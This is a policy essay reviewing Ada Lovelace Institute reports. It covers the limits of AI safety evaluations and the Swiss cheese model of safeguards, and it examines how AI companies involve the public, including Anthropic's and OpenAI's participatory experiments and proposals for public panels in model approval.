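"Under the radar?" proposes combining several safeguards, on what safety researchers call the "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The safeguards include binding codes of practice, legal audits, incident reports, post-market monitoring, and evaluations of the data, the model and its uses. This works best if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Evaluations and audits could both miss a risk that nobody had thought of. Post-market monitoring is more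 likely to catch it, but only after release.

Evaluations don't help if companies can ignore the results. An interviewee from an AI developer described a culture of wilful ignorance at some companies, which avoided evaluations so that nobody could later hold them responsible for a known flaw. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends legal rights of access for outside evaluators, certification schemes and red lines set by government. It also asks regulators to state what they want to learn from evaluations, and says that affected communities, who are largely absent from evaluations, should help design them.

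### How people received the report

Trade publications largely repeated the findings. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quoted Andrew Strait, a contributor to the report, who said of the tests that policymakers should be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone". UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* emphasised that the matter was urgent for governments. TechCrunch's article, which The Catalyst republished as *Many safety evaluations for AI models have significant limitations*, stressed how easily companies could game the tests.

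Jones told Frazier and colleagues that the response had been generally favourable, but did not name any regulator that had changed its approach. He also acknowledged that much of the argument was already circulating. Four months earlier, Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, had reported in TIME that the tests were far from ready. *Under the radar?* was useful mainly because it collected these doubts and attributed them to people who run evaluations.

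CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, is more positive and calls evaluations the best tool available for understanding AI risks. That may well be right, but evaluations could still be too weak to use for licensing.

### Which findings still hold

The lack of standards is less severe than it was. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a ten-member network of government institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The British government has also taken up the idea of supporting independent evaluators, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). There has been less progress on the power to act on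 the results. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single British body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. Access to models before release still formally depends on developers' consent in Britain and the United States.

Applying test results to real use is still an unsolved problem. In September 2026 Britain's National Physical Laboratory asked for evidence on which problems in AI testing it should tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, writes that buyers still need to know how far a result applies in their own setting, where the data, working practices and human oversight may all differ.

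The Institute has since raised a similar doubt about its own remedies. Its study *Measuring Up*, reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026), found that the British government lacks ways to tell whether its oversight of AI works. In the Swiss cheese model, this means nobody has measured the gaps in the layers of oversight.

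## The "Going public" study of public participation at AI companies

Whoever approves an AI model has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and tests can only inform those decisions. In *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of software that controls patients' oxygen slightly less well than hospital staff do. The software may still be worth having if it saves enough staff time for more people to get care. A trial can measure the loss of quality and the time saved, but someone has to judge whether the time saved justifies the loss, and patients may judge that differently from hospital managers.

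People can also overlook a harm. Some medical algorithms systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients because they relied on past health spending. A clinical trial may not reveal this kind of fault unless somebody thinks to look for it, and the people affected are more likely to do so.

This is the main argument for public participation, which means involving members of the public in decisions about a technology. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) examined how AI companies do this. They presented their results at an academic conference in June, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer discussion paper for policymakers, also called *Going public* (2023), in December.

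### From surveys to shared control

The best-known scale of participation is Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" from 1969, which has eight rungs from "manipulation" to "citizen control". Arnstein, who wrote about city planning, classed consultation as tokenism because real participation, in her view, means sharing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses a gentler scale with five levels and doesn't treat the higher ones as always better:

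| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Inform | A company publishes a description of its model and the model's limits. |
| Consult | A company surveys its customers. |
| Involve | A panel of people with relevant experience discusses how an organisation should use data. |
| Collaborate | Residents of Knowle West in Bristol work with architects to plan affordable homes. |
| Empower | A team of trans and non-binary people designs a voice assistant and makes all the decisions. |

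### Who the researchers interviewed

Groves and colleagues asked how AI companies understand participation, which methods they use and what obstacles they face. They interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts for an hour each. According to the conference paper, the interviews ran from September 2022 to January 2023, although the discussion paper says at one point that they began in spring 2022.

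The researchers had difficulty recruiting people. They sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people explicitly declined, a couple of them because of burnout. Three of those who took part refused to let the researchers quote them. P3, an employee of a large company, supplied seven of the 15 quotations that the conference paper attributes to individual interviewees, including most of the sharpest ones.

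Most interviewees were already interested in participation, so they don't represent the industry. This makes their account of how few participation projects exist more convincing, because they were the people most likely to know about them. But employees of large technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, so some may have kept quiet about projects they knew of.

### What companies do, and what stops them

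Most interviewees thought involving the public would help to make AI good for society, for example by including marginalised groups or sharing power. Many also saw a commercial benefit. "It should be for good business, right?" said one, who expected companies to make more money from products that met people's needs. Several thought the commercial argument was the only one that would persuade shareholders.

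The interviewees named 19 methods, from surveys to citizens' juries, in which members of the public study a question and make recommendations. But Groves and colleagues found that they had mostly heard of these methods, not used them. The most common method in practice was consultation, usually with specialists in fields such as law or health instead of the public. One interviewee described bringing in experts under confidentiality agreements that made the results the company's property. Companies tended to consult late in development, when they wanted quick feedback on something they had already built. An outside expert called such consultation "window dressing", or a way to improve a product.

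Time and money were the most obvious obstacles. One practitioner said that in a product team, "your goal is to ship product". Another would have spent more time on public engagement, but thought it more urgent to fix a problem they already knew about, which was that the company's language model had to become more truthful. It was also often unclear who was responsible for participation. The staff who wanted to consult the public might work in an ethics or policy team, separate from the engineers who would have to act on the results.

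Some practitioners worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One interviewee, P3, recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described how a company could use a brief conversation as cover: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Researchers call this "participation washing". Because they feared it, some interviewees wondered whether it would be better not to consult anyone.

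Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. One interviewee said describing the methods could give away intellectual property, and others worried about bad publicity. As a result, practitioners elsewhere couldn't learn from earlier attempts.

The few public examples suggest that larger exercises don't necessarily give participants more influence. Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts held a citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people on automated decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no clear process by which the jury's views would reach DeepMind's researchers. Meta and Stanford University later consulted several thousand people in more than 30 countries about bullying and harassment on Meta's services. One of the project's advisers thought the participants could have had more power over the decision.

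### The difficulty with foundation models

Foundation models have no fixed use, which makes them hard to test and hard to consult the public about. An interviewee contrasted them with medical devices, where "you have this very specific intended use". One practitioner had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful.

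It is unclear how serious this problem is. The discussion paper's summary says that using participation with foundation models "requires further research", while its findings chapter says the methods "are not well-suited" to them. The second statement goes further than the evidence. In the conference paper, three interviewees saw a need for public involvement in general-purpose systems whose uses were unclear, and two more worried about how to do it while the technology was changing so fast. They described a difficult task that some of them thought companies should attempt. The practitioner whose discussion had been unfocused suggested starting from a specific technology instead.

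### How the study was taken up

The study first appeared as a paper at the Association for Computing Machinery's academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In that paper, Groves and colleagues joined many of their interviewees in asking governments to encourage participation through regulation and funding. The discussion paper makes no firm policy recommendations, but it suggests that governments could require some public involvement in the AI systems they buy. It also argues that industry should not lead the writing of standards for good participation.

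The Institute continued working on the subject in a year-long project with the University of Sheffield, University College London and the Alan Turing Institute in 2024 and 2025, which produced Public Voices in AI's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*. The project collected evidence on public views of AI and on ways to involve different groups, especially those AI harms most. It shows that researchers were still interested in the subject, but not that companies changed their practice because of *Going public*.

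### OpenAI and Anthropic

The discussion paper's acknowledgements list eight interviewees by name, including people from Google DeepMind, Stability AI and Hugging Face, and Meta as a company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed, but some interviewees chose to remain anonymous, so people from either company may still have taken part. The paper's information about both companies comes from public sources.

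OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid workers, who judged the model's answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not count this as meaningful participation, because the company usually sets the criteria and nobody asks the workers how the technology should be designed or governed. The Institute was more hopeful about the grants OpenAI announced in May 2023 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and called them one of the most significant signs of industry interest so far.

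The Institute was harsher about Anthropic's "constitution", a list of principles the company uses to train its model, Claude. Despite the political language, people outside the company had no say in choosing the principles, so the Institute concluded that the process did not even amount to consultation.

This was a fair description of the first constitution, but it was out of date by the time the discussion paper appeared in December. In October, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had published the results of an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported principles into a second constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model was about as good at language and mathematics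 as one trained on the company's constitution, and showed less bias on the BBQ benchmark.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

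OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 that applied and gave each $100,000. The teams ran separate experiments with their own participants. In January 2024, OpenAI said it would set up a group to build on their ideas. In August 2025, it reported the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, who had ranked different answers from a model. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules in response and decided against other changes.

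These exercises gave the public some influence over how a chatbot answers, but the companies chose the questions and decided which results to adopt. They didn't ask participants whether a model was safe enough to release. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that when a company sets such narrow limits, participation can become "mere rubberstamping".

There is still a case for limited exercises. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company can train a model on principles the public prefers without making it less capable, and the principle on disability came from people outside the company. One interviewee called such efforts "lukewarm" but still thought they were a step forward, since companies answer mainly to shareholders and customers. Publishing an exercise also lets outsiders compare what people asked for with what the company did.

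### Giving the public a say in approval

If a regulator had to approve models, the public could take part without depending on a company's goodwill. In *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a regulator unsure about a model could consult a representative panel, a jury of members of the public, or a panel of people at higher risk of harm. Such consultation could also make the regulator less dependent on industry experts. The Institute doesn't choose between these options or say whether the regulator would have to follow the advice it received.

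Its model is how the FDA involves patients, an approach that two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees also said AI could borrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* lists several ways for patients to take part, including public comment, listening sessions and a programme for patient representatives. One FDA advisory committee is made up entirely of patients, caregivers and people from organisations that represent them.

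Patients can influence the FDA through these routes, but they don't make the decision. *Safe before sale* notes that if the FDA delegated a decision to a committee, only scientifically qualified members could vote. An exact copy of this system for AI would therefore rank in the lower half of the Ada Lovelace Institute's five-level scale. That is a modest result for an organisation which holds that nobody can legitimately make decisions about AI without the views of the people it affects most.

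An advisory role may still be sensible. A jury of ordinary people can judge how much risk would be acceptable in return for benefits such as faster medical research, but it needs experts to estimate whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This works less well when experts alone decide what to measure, because the jury can't weigh a harm that nobody tested for.

In *Under the radar?*, which addresses this earlier stage, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that existing evaluations seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest, and that red teams lacked diversity. The paper suggests that regulators could require public participation in designing evaluations and in deciding what should follow from the results. Participation in those decisions matters more for approval, because a test score has no effect until somebody decides what level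 is unacceptable.

A panel would be easiest to run at the later approval gate for high-risk uses, where patients could discuss a particular hospital system. At the main gate, it would face the same lack of focus that the interviewees described. The regulator could narrow the question by asking, for example, whether a company should release a model when tests can't rule out that it would help criminals hack a hospital. New models appear so often that a standing panel would probably be more practical than a new jury for each one. Its members would gain experience, though they might become less like the public they were chosen to represent.
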